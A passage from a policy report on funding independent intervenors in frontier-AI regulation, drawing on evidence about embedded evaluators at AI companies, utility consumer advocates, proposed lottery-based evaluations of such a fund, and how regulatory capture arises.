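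EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's control over the redaction categories, which had already limited what METR could publish. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could at least disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

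OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

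The rule on employees' statements is probably the most restrictive for an intervenor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. In a rate case, the judge could order the employee to testify.

Delay could also make a finding useless to intervenors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But if an agency must decide within thirty days and the company takes sixty to fix the problem, the finding will come out after the decision. An AI agency should give such findings to the parties' approved experts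 immediately and delay only the public version.

Some of the terms are worth copying. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. An intervenor could take a list of refusals to a judge, who could order the company to hand over the missing files.

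### Why an evaluator is not an intervenor

Evaluators report what they find, while intervenors argue on behalf of particular people that an official should act on those findings. In the security-model case, METR might find that the model can break into an unrepaired hospital network in twenty minutes. It would not normally argue that six months is too short for rural hospitals, question the company's witnesses, or appeal. If it did, other parties would have reason to doubt the neutrality of its later findings.

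Evaluators' access also depends on the company's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners work for a government that can give the bank orders. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public funding and guaranteed access would address part of Gyges's criticism, but evaluators would still not argue on behalf of a client.

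Evaluators' reports could be excellent evidence for intervenors if the other parties can test them. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so the public should not have to rely on experts' opaque judgement. An agency that relies on an evaluator's report should therefore let the parties' experts read the unredacted version under a protective order and question the people who wrote it.

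### Finding experts the companies do not pay

METR's study of Anthropic occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, on one question about one company. If an agency heard thirty cases a year, each needed that much work and an expert worked 46 weeks a year, intervenors would need

30 × 27.5 ÷ 46 ≈ 18 full-time experts.

Most cases would need less, but eighteen would still be hard to find. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists today. It recommends that government examiners do the work until one develops. Intervenors can't wait for that market, and would compete with both the government and the companies for the same people.

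Many of the existing experts know people at the companies. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Goodfire has a more obvious commercial connection. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

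Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An intervenors' fund could apply that rule to its experts and also bar anyone negotiating for a job with the company. Excluding everyone with friends there would leave hardly anyone who has worked on frontier models, so the fund should require experts to disclose social ties and let the other parties question them about those ties.

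Some issues don't need such a specialist. For example, the person who knows how slowly hospitals repair their software probably works in a hospital. University researchers could test models that are already public, though some fear that a company will close their accounts or sue them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended legal protection for third-party evaluators, which would help researchers who have no agreement with the company.

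Intervenors could spread the cost of technical help by sharing an office. Five or six engineers with clearances could run the reading room, repeat the company's main tests once and give every party the results, so that four groups would not each pay an expert to do the same work. The office would have to keep each party's requests confidential, because the groups may want opposite outcomes. If small software firms ask how to show that the model is safe, for example, a patients' group should not learn of it. The engineers could also make a mistake that nobody else could notice, so some of the money should stay available for outside experts who disagree with them.

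AI tools could cut the cost further. METR used most of its free access to Anthropic's models for data analysis, and a small group could use a model to search thousands of pages of answers or find inconsistencies between spreadsheets. However, the best tools come from the companies the groups would oppose. A group that uploads its draft questions to a company's chatbot may be giving its opponent a copy, and uploading a confidential file would probably breach the protective order. The group could instead run a model that anyone can download on the reading room's own computers, though it might be less capable.

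The company will have the same tools and could use them to produce ten times as many documents as before. The agency should limit the size of filings and require a human expert to sign each piece of testimony and answer questions about it.

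## Measuring whether representation changes decisions

Suppose the patients' group asks the agency to limit the security model to vetted users for eleven months, the company asks for six, and the agency chooses eleven. The group's request may not have changed the decision, even though the group will tell its funders that it won. The agency's staff may have favoured eleven months from the start, the public advocate may have persuaded them, or the company may have asked for six months expecting to get eleven.

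The group may have achieved up to four things. It took part if it filed testimony. It added evidence if it put something in the record that nobody else would have supplied, such as the figures on how slowly hospitals make repairs. It changed the decision if the agency would otherwise have chosen differently. It improved the decision for the public if the extra five months did more good than harm, including the harm to hospitals that had to wait for a tool that could have found their weak points. Counting testimony measures the first, but the other three depend on what would have happened without the group, which nobody can observe.

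### Michigan's half a billion dollars

Michigan's board, which commits grants before the work begins, reports to the legislature each year on what the grants achieved. Westbrook and colleagues reproduce its table of the twelve grants that closed in 2024. The grants total about $821,000, and the savings it lists for them total about $598 million, or $729 for every dollar granted.

Three cases appear twice in the board's table because two grants paid for work on each, and both rows show the full saving. Counting each case once reduces the total to about $454 million, or $552 for every dollar.

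| Case | Grants | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|
| DTE Gas, rates | $77,138 | $152 million |
| DTE Gas, depreciation | $72,500 | $150 million |
| Consumers Energy, electricity rates | $150,700 (two grants) | $124 million |
| DTE Electric, rates, 2023 | $161,700 (two grants) | $19.6 million |
| Consumers Energy, gas rates | $73,700 | $5.9 million |
| I&M, electricity rates | $121,000 (two grants) | $1.3 million |
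| DTE Electric, rates, 2024 | $86,818 | $0.6 million |
| Regional transmission planning | $71,500 | $0.1 million |
| DTE Electric, review of 2022 power costs | $6,167 | Case still open |
| Total | $821,222 | $453.5 million |

A return of 552 to 1 warrants suspicion. The highlights that Westbrook and colleagues take from the board's report compare what a company requested with what it received. In one case, DTE requested a 13.9 per cent increase in residential electricity rates and received 6.38 per cent, and the report attributes the difference to two grantees. But the commission's staff also examined the request, as did the attorney general, whose consumer advocates receive about $1.9 million a year from the same fund.

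The group's effect is the difference between the commission's decision and the one it would have made without the group. Comparing the decision with the company's request also counts cuts the commission would have made anyway. Suppose a company needs $60 million and asks for $100 million because it expects a cut. The commission's staff alone would have brought the figure down to $65 million, and the group's expert gets it down to $60 million. The group saved $5 million, but comparing the decision with the request gives $40 million, and that figure grows as the company inflates its request.

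The table also seems to divide credit inconsistently. Consumers Energy asked for $136 million more from its gas customers and settled for $35 million, a cut of $101 million. The table lists the saving as $5,941,176, a seventeenth of that cut, so the board may have split the credit equally among seventeen parties. The three largest entries are round figures that look more like undivided totals. If the board had credited its grantees with a seventeenth of those as well, total savings would be about $53 million instead of $454 million. The total therefore depends heavily on how credit is divided, though an equal share is no closer to the true effect, since one party may have done all the persuading.

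Some of the savings may also be postponed costs. In a depreciation case, regulators decide how quickly customers pay for pipes and other equipment. Slower payment lowers today's bills and leaves more for later customers to pay.

The grants may still have been worthwhile. If the grantees' effect were only 1 per cent of the $454 million, customers would have gained more than five times what the grants cost. But the table can't show whether the effect was 1 per cent, 50 per cent or nothing.

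### Better starting points than the company's request

A commission's staff usually recommend a figure too, which makes a better baseline. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes an Illinois case in which Commonwealth Edison asked for an 11 per cent return on equity, the profit a utility may earn on its shareholders' money. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The staff recommended 10.19 per cent. The commission allowed 10.045 per cent and commented on the value of the board's approach.

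The cut was 0.955 percentage points from the company's request and 0.145 points from the staff's figure. The 0.145-point difference is a more believable estimate of what the board's expert added, though other parties may have influenced the commission too.

An advocate's influence is easier to see when the advocate starts the case. In 2011 New Jersey's advocate asked for an investigation of Jersey Central Power & Light, arguing that the company was earning 3.9 percentage points more than its allowed return. According to Ivey Business School, the regulator eventually cut the company's allowed revenue by 20 per cent, which took $5.74 off the average monthly bill. The regulator had not acted on its own before the request, though it might have done so later. Fremeth and colleagues note that such cases are rare because an advocate must first show that the company is earning too much.

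Most of advocates' claims about their own results have no baseline. Alberta's advocate said that its work in 2013 saved customers C$38.3 million, a 400 per cent return on its budget. The Citizens Utility Board in Illinois claims to have saved customers more than $20 billion since 1984, which Ivey Business School's brief gives as a 300 per cent return. Those two figures are inconsistent, because at its listed budget of about $1.6 million a year, the board would have spent roughly $51 million over that time, and $20 billion is about 390 times as much. Katz and Schneider write that advocates have "consistently delivered meaningful wins", but they interviewed ten current and former advocates and did not compare their states with states that had no advocate.

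### What a public advocate does to a utility's profits

Researchers can better estimate an advocate's effect by comparing many cases with and without one. *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions* (Holburn and Spiller, 2002) made this comparison for electricity rate reviews in the 1980s. After allowing for other differences between states, it found that commissions set utilities' returns 0.19 to 0.37 percentage points lower where there was an advocate.

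They then worked with Fremeth to extend the work to 1,349 major rate reviews of 186 electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. The new study in effect compared each state before and after it created an advocate. This removes the influence of anything about a state that stays the same, such as its geography or a long tradition of tough regulation.

The researchers also had to account for years without a rate review. A commission normally sets a return only when it reviews a utility's rates, and a utility tends to ask for a review when it expects a good result. If an advocate deters the weaker requests, the remaining reviews will be those in which the company was confident, and a simple comparison will understate the advocate's effect. Fremeth and colleagues therefore estimated the chance of a review in each year and used it to adjust their results. This raised the estimated effect from 0.33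 to 0.45 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points either way.

The effect was larger for dominant companies, probably because advocates with small budgets concentrate on the cases that matter most. If *M* is a utility's percentage share of its state's electricity sales, the estimated reduction in its return is

0.387 + 0.002*M* percentage points.

That comes to 0.45 points for the average utility, with a share of about 31 per cent, and 0.59 points for a sole supplier.

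In 2007 the average utility had $1.75 billion of shareholders' equity, so a reduction of 0.45 percentage points was worth about $7.9 million a year, or 0.56 per cent of its revenue. Spread evenly over all customers, the saving would have been $6.12 a year for each household. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a Canadian consumer group, claims that intervenors reduce Ontario's rates by 3.8 per cent on average, nearly seven times as much.

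A small percentage can still justify an advocate's budget. Customers in a state with four average utilities would save about $32 million a year, some sixteen times an advocate's budget of $2 million. Shareholders would lose the same amount, so whether the public as a whole is better off depends on whether the old return was too high. The study did not test whether utilities with lower returns invested less or had more power cuts.

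Households seem to have gained more at the expense of other customers. In states with advocates, residential rates were lower relative to business rates, by enough to save the average household $42 a year. This result is much weaker because, as Fremeth and colleagues warn, it depends on the three states that acquired an advocate between 1990 and 2007. The study counts California, one of the three, as having an advocate from 1996, but a separate branch of the state's commission had been arguing for customers since 1984. California also had an electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001, which could have distorted its rates.

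Utilities were also 14 percentage points less likely to face a rate review in any given year if their state had an advocate, compared with a usual chance of about 28 per cent. Fremeth and colleagues suggest that companies controlled their costs better because they expected an advocate to challenge them. That would be good for customers, but fewer reviews can also hurt them. Interest rates and allowed returns fell after the mid-1980s, so a utility that avoided a review could keep an older, higher return for longer.

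These studies concern permanent public offices, and nobody seems to have done a comparable study of intervenor compensation. An early comparison of twelve states, cited by Ivey Business School, found that advocates were more effective in hearings than grass-roots citizen groups, so a grant to a small group may not have the same effect as an advocate. Connecticut has ordered an outside evaluation of its compensation programme, due by the end of 2026. But the programme had only five applicants in its first round, too few to show much about its effect on decisions.

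### States that wanted lower rates anyway

States that created consumer advocates differed systematically from those that did not. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) studied why 31 of 46 states created one between 1970 and 1995. Rising fuel costs and having neighbours with an advocate made it more likely, but politics mattered more. In an otherwise average state, the chance of creating an advocate in a given year rose from about 2.6 per cent to 10.9 per cent if Democrats held both the legislature and the governor's office.

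Democrats were most likely to create an advocate when they expected to lose power. Their estimated chance of doing so was 20 per cent a year when their prospects of re-election were worst and less than 1 per cent when they were best. Holburn and Vanden Bergh explain that a secure government can oversee the commission directly, while an insecure one wants to leave an office that its successors will find hard to abolish.

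This makes it hard to tell what the advocates achieved. A government that creates an advocate to lower rates may also appoint commissioners who favour customers, and returns may then fall whatever the advocate does. States also often acted after a sudden rise in bills, and unusually high bills tend to come down anyway. Fremeth and colleagues list seventeen states that created an advocate in or after 1980. Thirteen had done so by 1984, so for most of the seventeen the study has only a few years of data from before the advocate existed.

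The study might instead understate the advocates' effect if the governments that created advocates also appointed Democratic commissioners. Fremeth and colleagues found that, other things being equal, an all-Democratic commission allowed returns about 0.3 points higher than one with no Democrats.

The researchers tried to separate the advocate's effect from that of state politics by looking at which states had an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the government. States with an ombudsman were more likely to have an advocate. Ombudsmen take no part in rate cases, so any connection between them and utilities' returns should come from the advocates. Using this method, they estimated the effect at 0.83 points. But the researchers themselves think the two offices go together because both reflect a pro-consumer mood in the state. That mood could also influence commissioners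 directly, so the larger estimate adds little confidence.

States that lost their advocates would provide a useful check. According to Ivey Business School, Georgia, New York and Wisconsin have dismantled theirs. If advocates lower returns, returns in those states should have risen afterwards relative to neighbouring states. For now, advocates seem likely to lower returns by a few tenths of a percentage point, and a larger effect is doubtful.

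A simple before-and-after study of an AI fund would have the same problem. A legislature willing to pay intervenors would probably also write stricter safety rules and choose stricter officials. If the agency then imposed more conditions on new models, the fund's supporters could credit the intervenors with changes that would have happened anyway.

### Settlements in Florida

Advocates also influence decisions by bargaining with companies before a hearing. Florida's Office of Public Counsel had fifteen staff, plus consultants, and a budget of $2.5 million, while the state's utility commission had 386 staff and $27 million, according to slides from the British energy regulator, Ofgem (2009). The slides also mention common doubts about American advocates, including that they have little effect and that they tend to favour larger users.

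Littlechild (2006), in *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida*, examined cases from 1976 to 2002. The Public Counsel helped settle more than 30 per cent of earnings reviews, which examine whether a company is making too much money, compared with 5 per cent of other cases. These settlements produced more than three quarters of the rate cuts from earnings reviews. The average cut was seven times larger with a settlement than without one.

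These figures show that a small office can be central to the largest reductions, but not that settling made a reduction seven times larger. The Public Counsel had most reason to pursue companies that were earning far too much, and those companies had most to fear from a hearing, so settlements would tend to accompany large reductions even if settling had no effect on their size. A 1989 study by Glenn Woroch, cited by Holburn and Vanden Bergh, has the same problem. It found that commissions made utilities absorb more of the cost of nuclear plants when advocates were heavily involved, but advocates may have chosen the most wasteful plants.

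The parties to a settlement may also give too little weight to the future. *A study of the negotiated-settlement practice in regulation* estimated from Florida data that both the advocate and the company cared more about the immediate change in rates than about the customer's average price or the company's revenue in later years. An advocate who accepts a quick rate cut in return for higher bills later has changed the decision but may have made it worse. An AI advocate who needed to show results could make a similar mistake by accepting a short delay to a release when years of monitoring would protect more people.

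Settlements had largely replaced litigation in Florida's electricity cases by the time Littlechild studied them in *The bird in hand*. *Negotiated Settlements and Customer Engagement in UK Utility Regulation* (Littlechild, Bush and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain has used settlements much less. There is therefore little British experience to compare with Florida's. Settlements also make an advocate's effect harder to measure, because the bargaining takes place outside the hearing and the final agreement may not show who conceded what.

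### What the people involved can tell an evaluator

Westbrook and colleagues interviewed or surveyed more than 64 advocates and regulators. They report near-universal support for intervenor compensation and conclude that it is a cost-effective investment. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, published their report with Gridworks, an energy policy organisation. The fund favours paying intervenors, takes part in utility cases itself, and helps community leaders in Illinois testify.

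The choice of interviewees probably made support for the programmes look stronger than it is. Some had asked to take part, and most had used, run or studied the programmes. No utilities appear on the published list of interviewees. Nearly everyone who works on a programme may sincerely believe in it, as Katz and Schneider's advocates did, but their belief is weak evidence of how many decisions it has changed.

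The interviews are more useful for learning how participation works and where it fails. A judge or commissioner can say whether an intervenor raised something the staff had missed. One interviewee pointed to cases about wildfires or particular places, where only the affected communities could supply some of the facts. Such accounts are some evidence that intervenors can improve the record.

The complaints deserve attention because they come from people who mostly support the programmes. Interviewees described groups that repeated one another's arguments without new analysis, and a few that joined a case only for the money. One person who loved having intervenors said that "it does slow everything down when the intervenors don't know the process." Nobody counted how often these problems occur, but the complaints show that an evaluation needs to measure costs and delay as well as benefits.

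### Who gives AI regulators evidence

There is no record of paid intervention in frontier AI cases to study, but federal agencies have often asked for written comments on AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses comments from 40 dockets, the public files in which ten agencies gathered responses to proposed rules and requests for information. The study kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments, mainly by leaving out copies of campaign letters and comments shorter than two pages. It then used a language model to find the sources each comment cited.

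Businesses submitted more of these comments than any other group but cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. The ratios below compare comments of equal length.

| Commenter | All citations, compared with businesses | Research articles, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil-society organisations | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
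| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match, which is a common worry. Business comments relied mostly on websites and typically had about four citations. Civil-society groups already supply a good deal of published evidence without a special fund, so an AI fund would have to show that it paid for work these groups would not have done anyway.

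A citation is only a rough measure of evidence, though. A professor may cite twenty papers without telling the agency anything new, and a company might add a great deal to the record by describing its own unpublished test results at length without citing anything. The study also left out supplementary attachments, where such results might be. It may also miss evidence from people affected by AI, such as an illustrator's one-page account of how she lost her clients, because the researchers excluded short comments, about 8,300 of which were from individuals.

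Tran and colleagues acknowledge their study doesn't show that any of this evidence influenced an agency, since many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Businesses may cite less in their comments because they have other ways to persuade officials, including lobbying and testimony to Congress.

Research on other federal rules suggests that counting how often agencies cite public comments can overstate the comments' influence. Tran and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to show a court that they considered the objections.

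This does not mean that one comment in three succeeded, because an agency may change its text for another reason and cite a comment that happens to agree. A comment can also succeed without changing the text, by persuading the agency to keep a rule that companies wanted to weaken. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research with mixed results. Some of it shows that agencies respond to comments, and to businesses more than to others, but large computational studies found weak links at best between what commenters asked for and what the final rules contained.

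Love's finding also casts some doubt on California's substantial-contribution test as a measure of influence. A commission could adopt a group's argument to defend a result it had already chosen. An award is therefore good evidence that the argument was useful to the commission, but weaker evidence that the argument changed the result.

### Testing an AI fund

An AI agency could learn more than the utility commissions have if it planned its evaluation before paying the first grant. It would need some cases, or parts of cases, in which groups were denied money for reasons unrelated to their quality, and it could create these by awarding grants by lottery.

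When a case opened, the agency would list the disputed issues, such as how long hospitals take to repair their software or whether the company tested old equipment. Its staff would write down how they expected to decide each one and seal the answers. The board that awards grants would pick out the issues that had good applications and, if it couldn't afford to fund them all, draw lots to decide which to fund. At the end, an outside evaluator would open the sealed answers and compare how often the agency had departed from them on funded and unfunded issues. The staff might also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the funding, but with enough issues those reasons should be about equally common in both groups.

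Suppose the agency departs from the staff's first view on 20 per cent of unfunded issues, and funding raises this to 40 per cent. By the usual formula, an evaluator who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the standard 5 per cent significance level, needs

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 79

issues in each group, or 158 in all. If the agency heard thirty cases a year with four suitable issues in each, it would have enough in about sixteen months. A lottery of whole cases would take more than five years. Smaller effects take much longer to detect. If funding raised the figure only to 30 per cent, the evaluator would need about 580 issues, or nearly five years of cases.

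If lots are drawn by issue, an expert paid to study one issue may also help with another in the same case, which would make the fund look less effective than it is. The evaluator should also compare issues by whether they won the lottery, even if a winning group later dropped out or a losing group found money elsewhere. Groups that take part without a grant are likely to be stronger than those that don't.

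The board should always fund work on the gravest risks and draw lots only among the rest, because it would be wrong to leave a serious danger unexamined for the sake of an experiment. The experiment would then provide little evidence about how well funding works for the gravest risks, which is a real but acceptable loss.

If legislators disliked lotteries, the agency could introduce funding for one company's cases at a time, in random order, at six-month intervals. With five companies there are 120 possible orders, so if funding had no effect, the chance that the true order would fit the results better than all the others would be 1 in 120. All five companies would face the same laws and officials throughout, so a change in political attitudes would be hard to mistake for an effect of the funding. The agency should keep the order secret until each start date, because a company that knew its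 date might rush an application through before its opponents had funding.

Whichever method the agency used, it should publish its measures in advance. Otherwise, the fund's supporters could search the results for something that had improved.

| Result | Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Groups that file testimony for the first time | Newcomers may repeat what others say |
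| Adding evidence | Facts or tests that reviewers, who do not know the author, find nowhere else on the record | New facts may be unimportant |
| Changing the decision | Departures from the staff's sealed answers | A change may be for the worse |
| Improving the decision for the public | Serious flaws that come to light within a year of release, set against the cost of delay to users | The worst harms may be too rare to count |

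The last measure is the hardest to get right. If one release in a hundred led to a disaster and funded intervention halved that risk, 79 funded cases would produce 0.4 disasters on average and 79 unfunded cases 0.8, a difference no evaluator could detect. Counting flaws is more practical because there will be many more of them, but a flaw counts against the agency only if somebody finds it. The agency should therefore pay for the same amount of testing after every release, whether or not intervenors took part.

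The agency should also decide beforehand what would count as failure. For example, it might commit to redesigning the fund if, across 580 issues, the funded ones took a month longer to decide and the agency changed its mind on them no more often than on the others. But it should check the evidence measure before cutting the fund. If reviewers found plenty of new facts and the decisions still did not change, officials may be ignoring good evidence, and cutting the fund would not fix that.

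## Protecting the scheme from capture

A year after the security-model case, the patients' group might support the same company's plan to limit its next model to vetted users for only three months. If the company had given the group $100,000 in the meantime, many people would conclude that it had bought the group's support. But hospitals might also have learned to make their repairs in three months, in which case the group would be right to change its position.

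### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve "capture" for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly shifts regulation in its own favor. Anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in terms that evidence could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from it. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

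Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* points out that an agency's decisions may match a company's wishes because the company and the public want the same thing, so a match alone does not prove capture. Documents that suggest capture can also be weaker evidence than they seem. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only what one interested person predicted.

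An investigator looking into the patients' group would first check how long hospitals now take to make repairs. If repairs still take eleven months, the group's new position is bad for patients. She would then need evidence that the company's money caused the group to change its position, such as an email making the gift conditional on the change. Such an email would prove a single corrupt bargain, but she would have to find a pattern to establish capture.

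The hardest part of protecting the scheme from capture is defining the public interest. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking to the aims legislators wrote into the statute. If an AI law ranked the people its public advocate must represent, investigators would have a definite standard to measure the advocate against.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from it. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If an intervenors' fund were weakly captured, the right response would be to repair it rather than close it.

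A strict standard of proof will miss some real cases of capture, so an AI agency should require it only before closing a fund or expelling a group. A warning sign should be enough for minor precautions, such as asking a group who funds it.

### Settlements, gifts and jobs from companies

A company can settle with a group by giving it something in return for dropping its objections. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether the group made a good bargain. State Farm, an insurer, asked California for a 30 per cent increase in homeowners' premiums. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog intervened, then joined a settlement with the company and the state's insurance department that allowed 17 per cent. Consumer Watchdog's *Lara's New Rules Threaten Voter-Enacted Rights to Challenge Insurance Rates* presents this as a victory for customers. The California Department of Insurance (2026) stressed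 that the group had supported a 17 per cent increase and might now ask for payment, which State Farm's customers could end up funding.

Neither account suggests that State Farm bought the group's silence. A clearer warning sign would be a benefit that goes to the group itself, such as a consultancy contract, rather than to the people it represents. An AI agency should make the parties disclose every such benefit and reject any term that stops a group from giving its evidence to someone else. The board that runs the intervenors' fund, not the company, should set the group's fees.

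Gifts can influence a group without any explicit bargain. In 2011, when AT&T was trying to buy T-Mobile USA, the gay-rights organisation GLAAD wrote to the FCC in support of the purchase. The press then reported that AT&T had given GLAAD $50,000, and GLAAD's president resigned within weeks. This did not prove that the money had changed GLAAD's position. But a telephone merger was an odd subject for a group that campaigns about how the media portray gay people, and the FCC could reasonably have asked why GLAAD took a position on it.

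*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the best account of how AI companies exert influence, based on interviews with seventeen experts from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by steering officials towards some risks and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine said that companies withheld information or released it selectively. One interviewee recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever had ties to the AI company DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

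According to one interviewee, companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their view. This influence is especially hard to prove because nobody changes what they say. The money only affects who can afford to keep talking. An AI fund could partly offset this influence by paying people whom no company wants to support.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they do not claim that companies have captured American AI policy. Companies have since put more money into groups outside government. In 2025 OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for non-profits and community organisations. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards.

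Anthropic's gift shows that company money can also support stricter rules. An intervenor funded by one frontier company might present excellent evidence against a rival's release and also give its donor a few months' lead. The fund's rules should therefore cover gifts from any AI company or major investor in one, not just the company in the case. A total ban would exclude many university laboratories, which need the companies' computing power for research. It might be better to require groups to disclose every gift and to exclude those that get more than 5 per cent of their income from the industry.

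Companies can also hire their critics. Carpenter and Moss mention an FCC commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of decisions that favoured industry, then left for a senior job at Comcast, a company the FCC regulates. They consider capture plausible in that case but not proven. Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much such moves have mattered in AI so far. Some expected them to matter more once regulation begins, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote the first rules.

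Companies will be just as keen to hire intervenors' experts. An expert who hopes to work for a company next year may not ask her hardest question, and nobody will notice. Barring experts who are negotiating for a job with the company would catch some of them, if they had to report negotiations immediately.

### Groups that live on awards

Groups that refuse company money depend more on whoever pays them instead. The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013) examined the ten groups that received the most intervenor compensation from 2008 to 2012. Together they received 84 per cent of the $25.5 million the CPUC awarded, and TURN alone received half. The table shows, for seven of the ten, the share of revenue that came from awards in the latest year for which the auditor had figures.

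| Group | Awards, 2008–2012 | Share of revenue from awards |
|---|---|---|
| The Utility Reform Network (TURN) | $12.7 million | 89% |
| Utility Consumers' Action Network | $3.0 million | 24% |
| Disability Rights Advocates | $1.3 million | 2% |
| Aglet Consumer Alliance | $0.9 million | 100% |
| Green Power Institute | $0.5 million | 100% |
| Rancho Peñasquitos Concerned Citizens | $0.5 million | 100% |
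| Natural Resources Defense Council | $0.4 million | Less than 1% |

A figure of 100 per cent can mean different things. Residents formed Rancho Peñasquitos Concerned Citizens to fight one power line, and it filed only one claim, so it had no future income to protect. The Green Power Institute is a programme of a larger organisation, which drew only 6 per cent of its revenue from awards. Aglet and TURN are better examples of repeat intervenors, which take part in many cases and may depend on compensation for income.

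If the commission had cut every award by a quarter, TURN would have lost about 22 per cent of its revenue and Disability Rights Advocates only 0.5 per cent. TURN therefore had more reason to choose arguments the commission would like and to join cases that paid well. The audit contains no evidence that it did either. TURN's dependence on awards also meant it relied little on companies or large donors.

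The auditor was more worried about missing checks. State law bars payment to groups that represent certain small businesses if earlier work before the commission gives them a conflict of interest, but the commission had no procedure for finding such conflicts. It also had no formal way to verify experts' qualifications. The former head of one group had claimed payment as a lawyer although he was not an active member of the state bar. The auditor could not examine groups' finances beyond the records supporting their claims, so it mostly had to ask them whether anyone else had paid for the same work. Disability Rights Advocates said others might have paid for part of its work, because grants had covered the gap between the commission's hourly rates and the group's usual rates.

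An AI fund should make access to a group's accounts a condition of payment. It could also award some grants for three years at a time, so that a group could displease the board in one case without immediately risking its staff's pay. A group that gets most of its income from the fund and never argues for anything the agency dislikes is a warning sign of capture.

### The fight over insurance intervenors in California

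The most bitter current dispute over paying intervenors concerns insurance. Proposition 103, which California's voters passed in 1988, lets anyone intervene in insurance rate cases and requires reasonable payment to those who make a substantial contribution. The state's elected insurance commissioner decides both the rates and the payments.

Consumer Watchdog receives nearly all the money paid to intervenors in California's insurance process. It earned $12.5 million over twelve years, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California takes aim at intervenor process* (2025), and $1.4 million in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Unveils Intervenor Reform Regulations* (2026). InsuranceNewsNet's *California's insurance commissioner targets Consumer Watchdog fees* reports that the group earned fees in 26 of the 28 cases on a list published by Commissioner Ricardo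 Lara. Lara complained that a few repeat participants dominated the process.

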